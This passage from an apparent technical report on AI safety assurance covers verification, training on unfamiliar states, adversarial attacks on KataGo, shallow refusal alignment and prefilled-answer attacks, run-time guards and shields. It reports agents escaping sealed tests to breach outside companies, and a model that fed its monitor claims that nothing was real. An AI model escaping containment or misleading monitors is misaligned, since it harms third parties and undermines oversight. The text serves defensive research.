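The 1/m rule makes it unlikely that one long, unusual episode adds many states at once, and it also leads to the main guarantee. Let F* be the smallest set that meets the limit ρ, with k* states. At most a share ρ of episodes leave F*, so as long as a share of more than 2ρ leave F, at least a share ρ leave F but stay inside F*. Because of the 1/m rule, the algorithm then adds, on average, at least as many states from inside F* as from outside it. Since F* has k* states, the expected size of the result is at most 2k*. Repeating the procedure and keeping the smallest result gives, with 99% probability,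 a set only slightly larger than 2k* with an escape probability of at most 2ρ + 2ε.

This guarantee is too loose to rule out rare disasters. On the grid, 250 cells covered just over 80% of episodes, so nearly a fifth left them. Each estimate needs a number of episodes that grows with 1/ε² and is well over 100 million for ε = 0.0001. If the fence stood in every sampled episode, the estimate also leaves out the chance that it falls.

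### When a proof is worth the effort

Proof is most useful when the harm is severe, the required entry rate is too low to verify by testing, and the dynamics are simple enough to describe with measurable limits. Sampling needs about 3 million runs without an entry to support a claim that the rate is below one in a million, whereas the proof for the clipped steering command takes one line of arithmetic.

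Developers should therefore look first for a simple limit, such as a clip or a maximum speed, that makes the excluded state unreachable under any policy. A proof about a particular network takes more work and becomes invalid when the weights change. For the larger 8-puzzle policies, a new proof would take more than 11 hours of computation after each retraining. Even a failed proof attempt can be useful if it finds a real path to the unsafe state.

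A proof that a state cannot be reached does not justify ending the policy's training and testing for that state, because the proof's assumptions about the floor, the fence and the forklift may not hold. Those assumptions belong in the register.

### Why language-model agents are out of reach

Policy predicate abstraction needs full access to the network and a formal model of the task, as *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out. For a language-model agent on the open internet, that model would have to include every website, program and person the agent might contact, and the starting states would include every text the agent might receive.

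The size and type of the network are also problems. The proofs in the table cover networks with at most 128 hidden neurons, while large language models have billions of parameters. Marzari and colleagues add that transformers, which these models use, contain operations that lack the straight-line structure many verification tools rely on. Transformers' decisions also depend on a history of varying length, which existing methods cannot represent well.

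Developers can still verify individual components. Suppose a firewall allows connections to a block of 256 internal addresses and drops everything else. A program can prove that no connection to any other address gets through, by comparing ranges of addresses instead of trying all 4.3 billion. The proof covers anything the agent could send, so it holds for any model. It assumes that the firewall software works as described and that nobody edits the rules.

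Proving that an agent cannot get out of a sealed exercise requires an invariant, which here is a set of machines that includes the agent's own and has no route from any machine in the set to one outside it. A correct proof about one firewall is not enough, because there may be another way out. Anthropic's internal research model, for example, got online through the target machines.

If the task requires open internet access, no such closed set exists, because the connection that lets an agent read a public website also lets it attack that website. Safety then depends on the model's behavior, which developers can test but cannot currently prove safe.

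## Training the policy on states it was not expected to meet

When tests show that a policy acts badly in an excluded state, and a better policy could have avoided the harm, the developer can train it in that state. This lowers the conditional failure rate but doesn't change the barrier. In the earlier example, the weight v on the robot's ledge sensor stayed at 0.1 because the sensor always read 0 in training. If some training episodes start at the open edge, the sensor reads 1 and every fall pushes v down. With a path reading of 1.2 and w still at 3, v must drop to about −8.2 before the robot drives forward less than 1% of the time.

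### Where the extra states come from

Developers have four main ways to put such states into training.

| Method | Source of the extra states | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied starting states | The developer sets them in a simulator | Can place the policy beyond a barrier that no action could cross | Covers only situations that somebody thought of |
| Exploration before each episode | A second policy that seeks unfamiliar states | Needs no list of states | Stops at any barrier that holds in the simulator |
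| Adversarial opponents | A second learner that looks for states where the policy fails | Finds weaknesses that nobody listed | Expensive, and may keep finding the same kind |
| Recovery examples | Demonstrations of getting from a bad situation back to safety | Shows the right action directly, without trial and error | Somebody has to know the right action |

The methods can be combined. For instance, a simulator can start an episode with the fence down and then let the robot explore.

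The developer must also decide how often the excluded state appears in training. If the fence is down in 5% of training episodes but only 1 in 10,000 real ones, training gives a fall 500 times its real weight. This does little harm if the robot can sense whether the fence is up, because it can learn a separate behaviour for each case, but a robot that cannot sense this must use one behaviour for both.

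Suppose the short route along the ledge returns 10 with the fence up and −90 with it down, while a detour always returns 9. If the fence is down in a share f of episodes, the short route returns 10 − 100f on average, so the detour is better whenever f is above 1%. Training with the fence down in 5% of episodes therefore produces a robot that always takes the detour and earns about 1 less per delivery in real use. Avoiding falls may justify that loss, but the developer should accept it knowingly.

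### Exploring before each episode

Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024), in *Explore-Go*, proposed a way to vary the starting states without writing a list. Each training episode runs as follows:

1. The program draws a random whole number k between 0 and a fixed maximum.
2. For the first k steps, an exploration policy acts. It ignores the task's reward and heads for states it has seldom visited.
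3. The policy in training then takes over. It treats the current state as the start of the episode and keeps no memory of the earlier steps.
4. The program trains this policy only on the steps after the handover. It can use the earlier steps to train the exploration policy.

When deployed, the policy skips the exploration phase. Because Explore-Go changes only where training episodes begin, it also works with *on-policy* algorithms, which learn mainly from the current policy's own actions and cannot use arbitrary extra data.

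How such training helps depends on whether exploration could have reached the test states. In *reachable generalisation*, every test episode starts in a state that some policy could have entered during training. More exploration then helps because the policy can be trained on the test states themselves. Even a policy that had memorised the right action for every reachable state would pass the test. In *unreachable generalisation*, no policy could have entered the test states during training, and a policy that is perfect in every reachable state may still fail in them.

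Exploration can still help there, as the cross-shaped grid with coloured backgrounds shows. Along the best routes in training, the colour perfectly predicts the best action. A policy can therefore succeed in training by learning "on this colour, go down", which is useless on a white background. Exploration takes the agent to every position on every colour, so colour no longer predicts the best action. Weltevrede and colleagues found that a standard agent learned all four variants but failed on white, while an agent trained with Explore-Go succeeded. They compare the extra states to *data augmentation*, which means adding altered copies of training examples so that a network learns to ignore irrelevant details.

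Explore-Go was also tested in Four Rooms, a grid of four connected rooms in which the agent has to find a goal. The doorways and the goal don't move during an episode, so a test layout is reachable only if some training layout has the same doorways and the same goal. The agents trained on 200 layouts and were tested on 200 unreachable ones. Explore-Go improved test performance with two different learning algorithms, though with one of them, PPO, performance on the training layouts got worse. Exploration steps counted toward the training budget, so the Explore-Go agents learned from fewer steps than the agents they were compared with.

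The improvement also appeared in a first-person maze, where the agent sees only a camera image, and in two simulated robot tasks. Most of these tasks consist of reaching a particular place or position, and none measured safety.

### Broader coverage can make the values worse

More varied data alone is not enough. Weltevrede and colleagues added a small share of random steps to the stored experience of a Four Rooms agent that learns action values. Its training performance barely changed and its test performance rose slightly, but the average error of its value estimates over all the training states increased.

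The increase comes from bootstrapping on actions that were never tried, which is the weakness RAVL is meant to fix. The resulting wrong targets can also hurt generalisation, because the network may have to learn a false pattern to fit them, such as a link between the value and a particular mix of colour and position.

Explore-Go reduces this error because the policy continues from the unfamiliar state and is trained on the results of its own actions. A rival method kept some copies of the agent exploring throughout training. It covered more of the possible states and actions than Explore-Go, but its value estimates were less accurate and its test results were worse. Raising the ordinary agent's exploration setting fiftyfold had a similar effect. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons don't fully separate the effect of coverage from that of accuracy.

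For the warehouse robot, this suggests letting it act from the open edge until the episode ends, as in the fourth step of the four-state chain. Training on only a few random snapshots of the edge could leave the value estimate there wrong. If the simulated fence never fails, exploration alone will not get the robot to the edge, so the developer also has to start some episodes with the fence down. If the exploration policy drives the robot off the ledge, the episode ends before the handover and the main policy learns nothing from it.

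### Opponents that steer a Go program into unfamiliar positions

Exploration leads to unfamiliar states regardless of how well the policy handles them, but an opponent can search specifically for states the policy handles badly. This kind of search has been studied most in the board game Go, in which two players place stones and capture groups by surrounding them.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by self-play. It uses a neural network to judge positions and a search to look ahead. Go programmers measure the amount of search in *visits* per move. Its opponents in self-play were about as strong as KataGo and chose moves in the same way, so positions that strong players avoid probably came up very rarely.

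In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to exploit a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves. While planning, it could query KataGo's network to predict replies, but it could not see the network's weights. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it easily. Its main strategy was the *cyclic attack*, in which KataGo forms a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's, fails to recognise that the ring is in danger, and loses all of it. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided.

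Such a weakness seems easy to repair in Go because the rules are fixed, the opponent has few legal moves, and a person can explain the defence to a beginner. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three defences.

The first defence was to vary the starting states. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written cyclic positions, later raising the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary's win rate fell from 97% to zero. But Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended program, and its win rate rose to as much as 92%, using 8% as much computation as the defence.

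They also found a different weakness, which the "gift" attack exploits. KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then cannot recapture, because a rule forbids repeating an earlier board position. KataGo's network had trained under that rule and received an input marking the moves the rule forbids.

The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest adversary, playing 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. After each round, KataGo beat the adversary it had just trained against more than 95% of the time when using a moderate amount of search. The final adversary still won up to 90% of games against the final KataGo.

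The third defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo's *convolutional* network builds its evaluation from small neighbouring areas of the board, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a strong program with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant points directly. The original adversary, which had not been trained against this program, won 2.5% of games, and a retrained one won 78%.

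The table shows how often new or retrained adversaries won. More visits make the defending program stronger.

| Defending program | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with added positions | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more added positions | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
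| KataGo after nine rounds | Final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| | New cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |
| | The same new attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made successful attacks harder to find, and extra search almost stopped one of the attacks. But none of the three programs withstood a new adversary, and all three still lost to cyclic attacks.

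### Why patching some positions left others open

The cyclic attacks differ in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human defender, who understands the general idea of a ring. KataGo's network apparently learned to handle the particular rings in its training games without learning that idea, so a ring of another shape could still defeat it.

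Such gaps are far more dangerous when an opponent can search for them. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of dangerous ring, and training fixes 990 of them. If rings turned up at random, the program would fail in 1% of them. But an adversary that finds one of the remaining ten can use it in every game. The entry rate for that ring then rises towards 1, and the average conditional failure rate over all rings no longer describes the danger. Partial coverage therefore helps much more against ordinary breakdowns, such as a rusty fence, than against an opponent.

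Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since changing the network did not remove it. They think training against enough different attacks might remove it, because KataGo could learn to beat any fixed adversary with little computation. But finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. They suggest faster methods of attack, training against a varied population of opponents, and programs that keep learning while an adversary probes them.

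No stronger defence for Go seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Related work has looked for more efficient ways to find states where a policy fails. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for game situations that expose a policy's mistakes without training an adversary. It also describes MAESTRO, which chooses the environment and the opponent together because an opponent may be dangerous only in certain environments. These tools could supply more varied training states, but the Go results show that a defence needs to be tested against a new adversary trained after the defence is complete.

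### A half-written answer is also a state

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the prompt and everything written so far, so a half-written answer is part of the model's state. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. A model that refuses from the first word never gets halfway through a harmful answer, so developers rarely check during training what it would do from that point.

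*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) showed that refusal training can get most of its benefit by changing only the first words of a model's answers. On a set of 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat, an early open chat model, began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version of the model without refusal training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers supplied the first words of a refusal, that share fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words, because the model had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues.

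In an extreme case, training could reduce the probability of the first harmful token to zero and change nothing else:

P(harmful answer) = P(first token) × P(rest, given first token) = 0 × 1 = 0

The model would always finish a harmful answer that had already begun, even though it would never start one itself. Qi and colleagues found a less extreme version of this pattern in real models. They compared the next-token probabilities of models with and without refusal training, and found large differences for the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much smaller ones later on.

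Neither of the usual training methods teaches a model to stop after it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers do not start to help with a harmful request and then refuse halfway. Reinforcement learning rewards only answers the model produces, and a model that always refuses at once almost never produces a harmful beginning. The model's habit of opening with a refusal is therefore what prevents harmful answers. This can fail when software supplies the opening words or when random sampling produces an unusual opening.

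*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why even complete refusals teach the model little from the tokens after the opening. When a model gives the correct next token a probability p, the training signal for that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. This factor is 0.98 for an unlikely opening token with p = 0.02, but only 0.01 for a later token with p = 0.99. The proof assumes that later tokens are almost certain, but in the models measured, the average probability rose sharply after the opening to only around 0.5. The theory therefore describes a tendency and not the exact size of the effect.

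### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 *recovery examples*, each consisting of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse straight away. Otherwise, they started the reply with the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained the model to continue with the refusal. The resulting text is abrupt and unnatural, so such examples hardly ever occur in normal training data. They also mixed in ordinary requests with the model's original answers to preserve its general ability.

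After this training, the model usually recovered when its answer began with harmful text. When the answer began with 5 harmful tokens, the share of harmful results fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. With 40 tokens, it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness dropped slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The training also helped against failures it had not directly covered, though less reliably. For prompts that an automatic search had optimised to cause harmful answers, the attack success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on one set of requests and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another. Further training on harmful data could still undo the refusals.

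Anthropic's boundary tasks apply a similar idea to agents by putting the model in situations where continuing is the wrong choice. These tasks reduced biased reasoning in a version of Mythos 5.

### How far into an answer the recovery lasts

Qi and colleagues' examples contained at most 100 harmful tokens, and their tests went up to 40. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested much longer beginnings, up to thousands of tokens. They counted an answer as recovered if a refusal phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens. The table gives results for several models, including Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters. Each range covers results on four sets of harmful requests.

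| Model and defence | Harmful tokens already written | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Typical open models, no added defence | 0 | About 100% |
| | 25 | Below 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no added defence | 100 | Below 25% |
| Gemma 2, no added defence | 500 | 0% to 1.3% |
| Gemma 2, recovery training | 500 | 47% to 61% |
| Gemma 2, Any-Depth Alignment by rethinking | 500 | 79% to 94% |
| Gemma 2, Any-Depth Alignment by probe | 500 | 99.7% to 100% |

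Recovery training still helped when the harmful text was far longer than in the training examples, but the refusal rate kept falling as that text grew. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training moves the failure later in the answer but does not eliminate it.

Zhang and colleagues' method relies on the short marker that chat software places before every answer. Refusal training has taught models to decide at this marker whether to refuse, and the researchers found that inserting it again in the middle of a harmful answer often triggers a refusal.

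In the *rethinking* version, the software pauses at intervals, such as every 100 tokens, inserts the marker into a copy of the conversation and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software ends the answer with it. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the answer. With this check, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time even after 500 harmful tokens.

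The *probe* version feeds the model's internal activity at the inserted marker to a simple classifier, which decides whether to stop. It kept refusal rates near 100% at up to 2,500 tokens, with almost no false alarms on ordinary tasks. The classifier was trained on thousands of labelled conversations, so its accuracy shows that the model's activity contains information about harm, but not that the model would act on that information on its own.

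Any-Depth Alignment is a guard rather than a form of training, because it leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy may output a few harmful tokens before the guard acts, and the guard gives no protection if the person running the model can switch it off.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the effect of recovery training can fade with further training. After 50 steps of training on harmless instructions, Gemma 2's refusal rate at 100 harmful tokens fell from 90% to 10%. A developer who adapts a model to a new task therefore needs to retest its excluded states, even if the new data is unrelated to safety.

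### Recovery from one kind of state may not carry over to another

Later work has strengthened refusals deeper into the answer. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, looked for tokens to which a model without refusal training gave a higher probability than the trained model did. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. Penalising these tokens while the model wrote its answer reduced harmful results from 47.5% to 0.2% when the answer already contained four harmful tokens. This required running two models at once, so the researchers built the penalty into training instead and report 48% to 98% fewer successful attacks.

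*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains models in stages. Its method suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard training, averaged over three models.

But bad states differ in more than depth. Lyu and colleagues considered answers that begin as a refusal and turn harmful partway through, and compared three kinds of training on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table shows how often the model went on to write harmful text after 50 harmful tokens.

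| Training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text partway through a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Recovery from a harmful start | 9.0% | 22.3% |
| Recovery from harmful text at the worst of 32 positions | 11.0% | 3.4% |

Training on harmful starts reduced failures in both kinds of state, but more than twice as many remained in the kind it had not covered as in the kind it had. The last method finds the position from which the current model is most likely to continue the harmful text, then trains the model to refuse from there. This method did well on both kinds of state. However, the experiment used an old, small model, and the researchers present the method as a first attempt.

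Training language models against adversarial opponents has a similar limit. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other, mainly so that the defender resists prompts a person could read. For one defending model, the success rates of two automated attacks that use such prompts fell from 45.0% and 48.8% to 7.2% and 10.0%. The success rate of an attack that adds unreadable strings of characters fell only from 61.6% to 25.3%.

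Training that improves refusals may also make a model worse in other ways. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three training methods on three open models. No method spread refusals widely through the network while also preserving general ability and keeping the refusals correctable with small edits.

Developers can measure how well their training carries over to new cases by training without one kind of excluded state and then testing on it. For the warehouse robot, they could train on missing fences and pushes from a forklift, then test what happens when somebody switches the robot on outside the fence. If the robot fails, training on that case fixes it, but the developers then need to test another kind of state to find out whether the robot has learned anything more general about ledges.

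## Detecting a broken assumption and falling back safely

Training can make a policy safer in the excluded states that someone anticipated. To handle the others, a developer can add a *guard*, a run-time check that detects a broken assumption and stops or replaces the policy's action. A guard leaves the policy unchanged, so a developer can add one even to a policy that nobody can retrain or verify.

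### Four design decisions

The developer has to decide what the guard measures, when it triggers, what it does instead of the policy's action, and whom it alerts. The table lists these choices for the two systems in the assumption register, supposing that the coding agent now works in a sealed test.

| | Warehouse robot | Coding agent in a sealed test |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Tilt of each fence post, distance to the ledge, speed | Whether any machine in the test can reach an outside address; every connection the agent attempts |
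| When it triggers | A post tilts or its switch goes silent, or the robot is about to lose the room it needs to stop | Any reply from outside, or any attempt to connect to an address that is not on the allowed list |
| What it does instead | Brakes and holds its position | Cuts the network, freezes the run and keeps the record |
| Whom it alerts | Floor supervisor and maintenance manager | The person on duty, who contacts the owner of any outside system the agent reached |

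The guard raises an alarm when a tilt switch sends no signal, because a forklift that knocks over a post may also cut the switch's cable. If the guard treated a missing signal as normal, it would miss the kind of accident it is meant to detect.

The alert matters because the people at risk may be outside the developer's organisation. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the earliest of the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 dated from April. Anthropic found all three by 24 July, a day after it began its review, and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. Nearly all of the delay came before the review began, and an alarm on the network connection would have removed that part.

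### Checking the barrier as well as the behaviour

A check on the barrier can give a warning before the policy does anything wrong. If a post falls while the robot is at the other end of the building, the guard has minutes to act, whereas a check on behaviour might not detect a problem until the robot approached the ledge. In a sealed test, a small program on each machine can similarly check the barrier by repeatedly trying to connect to a known outside address. If it gets a reply, the network is open, even if the configuration file lists it as closed.

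A barrier check covers only the barriers on its list. If somebody switches the robot on outside the fence while every post is upright, only the distance sensor can detect the problem. Behaviour checks have a different weakness, because the policy can influence their input. The monitor that flagged 1% of Mythos 5's actions was given the model's own claims that nothing was real, which a network probe doesn't take as input.

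Using both kinds of check helps most if they don't share a cause of failure. For instance, a monitor that runs inside the sandbox may fail when the sandbox does.

### Why looking one step ahead fails

Engineers who study *runtime assurance* pair an untrusted controller, such as a learned policy, with a simpler fallback controller. A switching rule chooses between them at every step. One popular rule lets the policy act as long as the predicted next state is safe. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, give a three-state counterexample:

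| Current state | If the policy acts | If the fallback acts |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Slope | Home |
| Slope | Crash | Crash |

At home, the rule predicts that the policy's action leads to the slope. The slope is not a crash, so the rule allows the action. On the slope, both controllers lead to a crash, so the rule cannot prevent one. Looking two steps ahead would fix this case, but looking any fixed number of steps ahead would fail on a long enough slope.

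A guard that doesn't look far enough ahead can intervene too late. For example, a vehicle that drives towards a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. A guard that looks 0.1 seconds ahead checks only the next metre, so it starts to brake about 1 metre from the wall. The vehicle hits the wall at √(10² − 2 × 5 × 1), or about 9.5 m/s, which is only 0.5 m/s slower than without the guard.

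Looking one second ahead would be just enough at 10 m/s. At 20 m/s, the vehicle needs 40 metres to stop but the guard checks only 20 metres ahead, so the vehicle hits the wall at about 14 m/s. At 2 m/s, the same guard brakes 2 metres from the wall, although the vehicle needs only 0.4 metres to stop.

### The recoverable set

The guard should instead check whether the fallback could still save the system after the policy's next action. A set of states is a *recoverable set* for a given fallback controller if it meets two conditions:

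- It contains no unsafe state.
- From every state in it, the fallback's action leads to another state in it.

The recoverable set is an inductive invariant for the fallback, so the proof methods for invariants apply, and the fallback is usually much simpler to analyse than the policy. The guard lets the policy act only if the next state would be in the recoverable set. Otherwise, the fallback acts. A system that starts in the set therefore stays in it, because the guard checks each of the policy's actions and the fallback never leaves the set. In the counterexample, the only recoverable state is home, so the guard blocks any policy action that leads onto the slope.

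For the vehicle, the recoverable set contains every combination of speed v and distance d with d ≥ v²/10. The guard still predicts only 0.1 seconds ahead. At a steady 10 m/s, the vehicle covers 1 metre in that time and must then have 10 metres left, so the guard brakes once the distance drops below 11 metres. If the policy could accelerate at 5 m/s² during those 0.1 seconds, the guard would have to brake below about 12 metres.

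### What the guarantee costs

A recoverable set depends on the fallback, and a poor fallback makes the guard too strict. Miller and colleagues change one entry in their example so that the policy's action on the slope leads back home. The policy could then move between home and the slope forever without crashing. But the fallback would still crash from the slope, so the guard keeps the system at home. With a reward of 1 for each use of the policy and a discount factor of 0.99, the guard reduces the return from 100 to 0.

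To avoid this loss, Miller and colleagues trained a neural network to do the switching. It gets a reward for using the untrusted controller and a penalty in unsafe states of

r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ))

Here r_max is the largest one-step reward and n is the number of states. The penalty for reaching even one unsafe state is larger than the total reward possible in a run, even if the penalty comes late and is discounted. So if a safe switching rule exists, the best rule under this reward is safe.

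The network was compared with a standard rule, which computes every position the vehicle could reach, on simulated vehicles that follow a leader. In cruise control, the standard rule used the untrusted controller 12% to 19% of the time, while the network used it 54% to 72% of the time. When ground vehicles also had to avoid an obstacle, the standard rule did better, using it 76% to 78% of the time compared with 49% to 54% for the network.

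The evidence for the network's safety comes from testing, since training may not find the best rule. The network had no violations in 100 random scenarios per task, which by the rule of three is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%. The penalty also has no effect on states that never occur in the training simulator.

Two lookahead rules violated safety in three cruise-control tests. Miller and colleagues present these violations as the counterexample occurring in practice. But they also write that they used the recoverable set for cruise control, which should have prevented them, so the counterexample is better evidence than the experiment.

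### Training with a safety filter

A *safety filter* checks every action and replaces the unsafe ones. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that using a perfect filter during training does not limit how good a policy can become, although many researchers believed that a filter would.

Their filter uses the largest set of states from which some policy could stay safe forever. This corresponds to a recoverable set for the best possible fallback, so in the modified example it would include the slope. A perfect filter leaves an action alone if every possible next state is in this set, and otherwise substitutes an action that meets this condition. The theorem has three parts:

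- Training never leaves the safe set, whatever the learning algorithm does.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary tasks of this type also converges with the filter, given the same technical conditions.
- The best policy learned with the filter, when run with the same filter, earns as much as the best policy that never fails.

The last part holds because the policy can propose any action, but the filter outputs only safe actions and can output all of them. Choosing the best proposal is therefore the same as choosing the best safe action.

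The theorem requires every episode to start in the safe set, the rewards to be bounded, and the dynamics, rewards and filter to stay the same. It covers the policy only when it runs with the filter, since a policy can come to rely on the filter's overrides. A filter that blocks some safe actions could still lower the return.

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car, which had to drive past four pillars to a goal in one task and follow a circle inside a square wall in the other. One filter used a neural network to estimate whether an action was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback, and allowed the action only if the car came to rest safely. A car at rest stays safe, so this check can identify a recoverable state without computing the set of all recoverable states.

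Over five training runs per task, the simulating filter had no violations. The network filter had some, but fewer than either of two methods without a filter. Final returns with a filter were at least as high as without one. On the circle task, the simulating filter also sped up learning, probably because the car wasted less time driving into the wall.

The count of zero violations covers only the training of the task policy, which took 100,000 to 150,000 steps. It excludes the 2 million steps for which Oh and colleagues first trained the fallback. Those steps use only computing time in a simulator, but on a real car they could include many of the crashes that the filter is supposed to prevent.

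### A filter has excluded states of its own

The braking guard relies on a deceleration of 5 m/s², which is correct for a dry floor. If oil on the floor halves the deceleration, the guard still starts to brake about 10 metres from the wall, and the vehicle hits the wall at about 7 m/s. "Floor too slippery to brake at 5 m/s²" is therefore an excluded state of the guard, and it belongs in the register with the policy's excluded states.

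The guard can test this assumption during ordinary driving by comparing the measured deceleration at each stop with the assumed value. If the measured deceleration drops to 2.5 m/s², a speed limit of 7 m/s brings the stopping distance back to about 10 metres.

The guard also needs an action for when the system is already outside the recoverable set. The definition of a perfect filter covers only states inside the safe set, so a program that follows it literally may do anything elsewhere. The planner that Vermaelen and Holvoet extended partly solves this problem, because it still has instructions for a robot that an outside force has moved to another valid state. From an unsafe state, though, it finds an action only if one step can restore safety, and it has no action for cells that the developer ruled out by assumption. A last resort such as "brake as hard as possible" guarantees nothing,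 but it is better than an arbitrary action.

### Shields built from written assumptions

For some shields, the developer writes down assumptions about what the environment will do and guarantees about what the system must do, both in a formal logic. A program then computes the *winning region*, the states from which the system can keep its guarantees as long as the assumptions hold. The shield blocks any action that would take the system out of this region.

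Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. Running it near methane could cause an explosion. The specification has two guarantees and two assumptions:

- Guarantee 1: if the water is high, the pump is on at the next step.
- Guarantee 2: if there is methane, the pump is off at the next step.
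- Assumption 1: after two steps of pumping, the water is no longer high.
- Assumption 2: high water and methane never occur together.

If they do occur together, the specification requires the pump to be both on and off, so no action is allowed and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

Their method monitors the assumptions while the system runs. When one fails, it pauses the agent and repairs the specification:

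1. It weakens the assumption until it allows what has just happened. In the mine, it can simply drop assumption 2.
2. It tests whether the system can still keep every guarantee. It cannot, because the environment can now produce high water and methane together.
3. It uses that counterexample to weaken a guarantee. Guarantee 1 becomes "if the water is high and there is no methane, the pump is on at the next step".
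4. It computes a new winning region and rebuilds the shield.

If the test in step 2 had succeeded, the method would have kept both guarantees and gone straight to the new shield.

Weakening guarantee 2 in step 3 would also remove the contradiction, but it would let the pump run in methane. Georgescu and colleagues protect guarantee 2 because they judge an explosion to be worse than high water. Logic alone does not determine this choice, so a developer should mark in advance which guarantees the repair must not change.

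The policies were trained in a simulated mine where assumption 2 held, then tested in one where it sometimes failed. Rewards are negative because they penalize electricity use, switching and high water. A run succeeded if it satisfied guarantee 2 and the weakened guarantee 1.

| Controller | Reward in the test | Success in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules from the original specification | −821 | 0% |
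| Fixed rules from the repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% |
| Learned policy, no shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learned policy, original shield, switched off when no action is allowed | −747 | 0% |
| Learned policy, self-repairing shield | −765 | 100% |

The learned policy earned only slightly less reward with the repaired shield than with the original one, and it did much better than fixed rules with the same success rate. But the success rate measures how often runs met a goal that the method had weakened, so a run in which methane kept the pump off while the water stayed high would count as a success.

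To guarantee that high water eventually clears every time, Georgescu and colleagues also had to assume that methane will always eventually clear again for at least two steps. No monitor can detect a violation of this assumption, because after any finite wait the methane might still clear. A monitor can only warn that the wait has been unusually long.

### When a repair comes too late

A second experiment used the video game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine must not run out of oxygen. The shield relied on the assumption that oxygen falls by one unit per step, but in the test it fell by two per step once it reached 48 units. The original shield then failed in every run. The self-repairing shield kept the oxygen guarantee in every run by dropping the goal of reaching some divers.

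The change came early enough for the submarine to surface from any depth. Under the specification, the submarine rises 4 units of depth per step and the maximum depth is 92, so surfacing takes at most 23 steps. At the faster rate of oxygen use, this requires at most 46 units, and 48 remained. If the change had come with 30 units left, the original shield could have allowed the submarine to be at the bottom, where no repair could have saved it. Repairing a specification therefore works only if the system can still recover under the true dynamics when the violation appears.

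Pausing the agent also has to be safe. Unlike a game, a moving vehicle can't simply be paused while a program searches for a new specification. Georgescu and colleagues note that this search can be slow for large specifications. A physical system needs a simple fallback, such as braking, that works while the specification is being repaired.

### Defaults for software agents

Nobody can write a complete specification for an agent that uses a computer, but a few defaults can provide much of the same protection. The most basic is to block every network connection except those on a short list. People notice when an entry is missing from this list because the agent can't make a connection it needs, whereas an entry missing from a list of blocked connections leaves a route open without anyone noticing.

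In SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*, Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck recommends denying outbound connections by default and logging every attempt. He argues that "a model's own judgement is not a containment control". Black Duck sells software-security products, but Anthropic's tests support his argument, since Mythos 5 kept acting at the same rate after writing that its target might be real.

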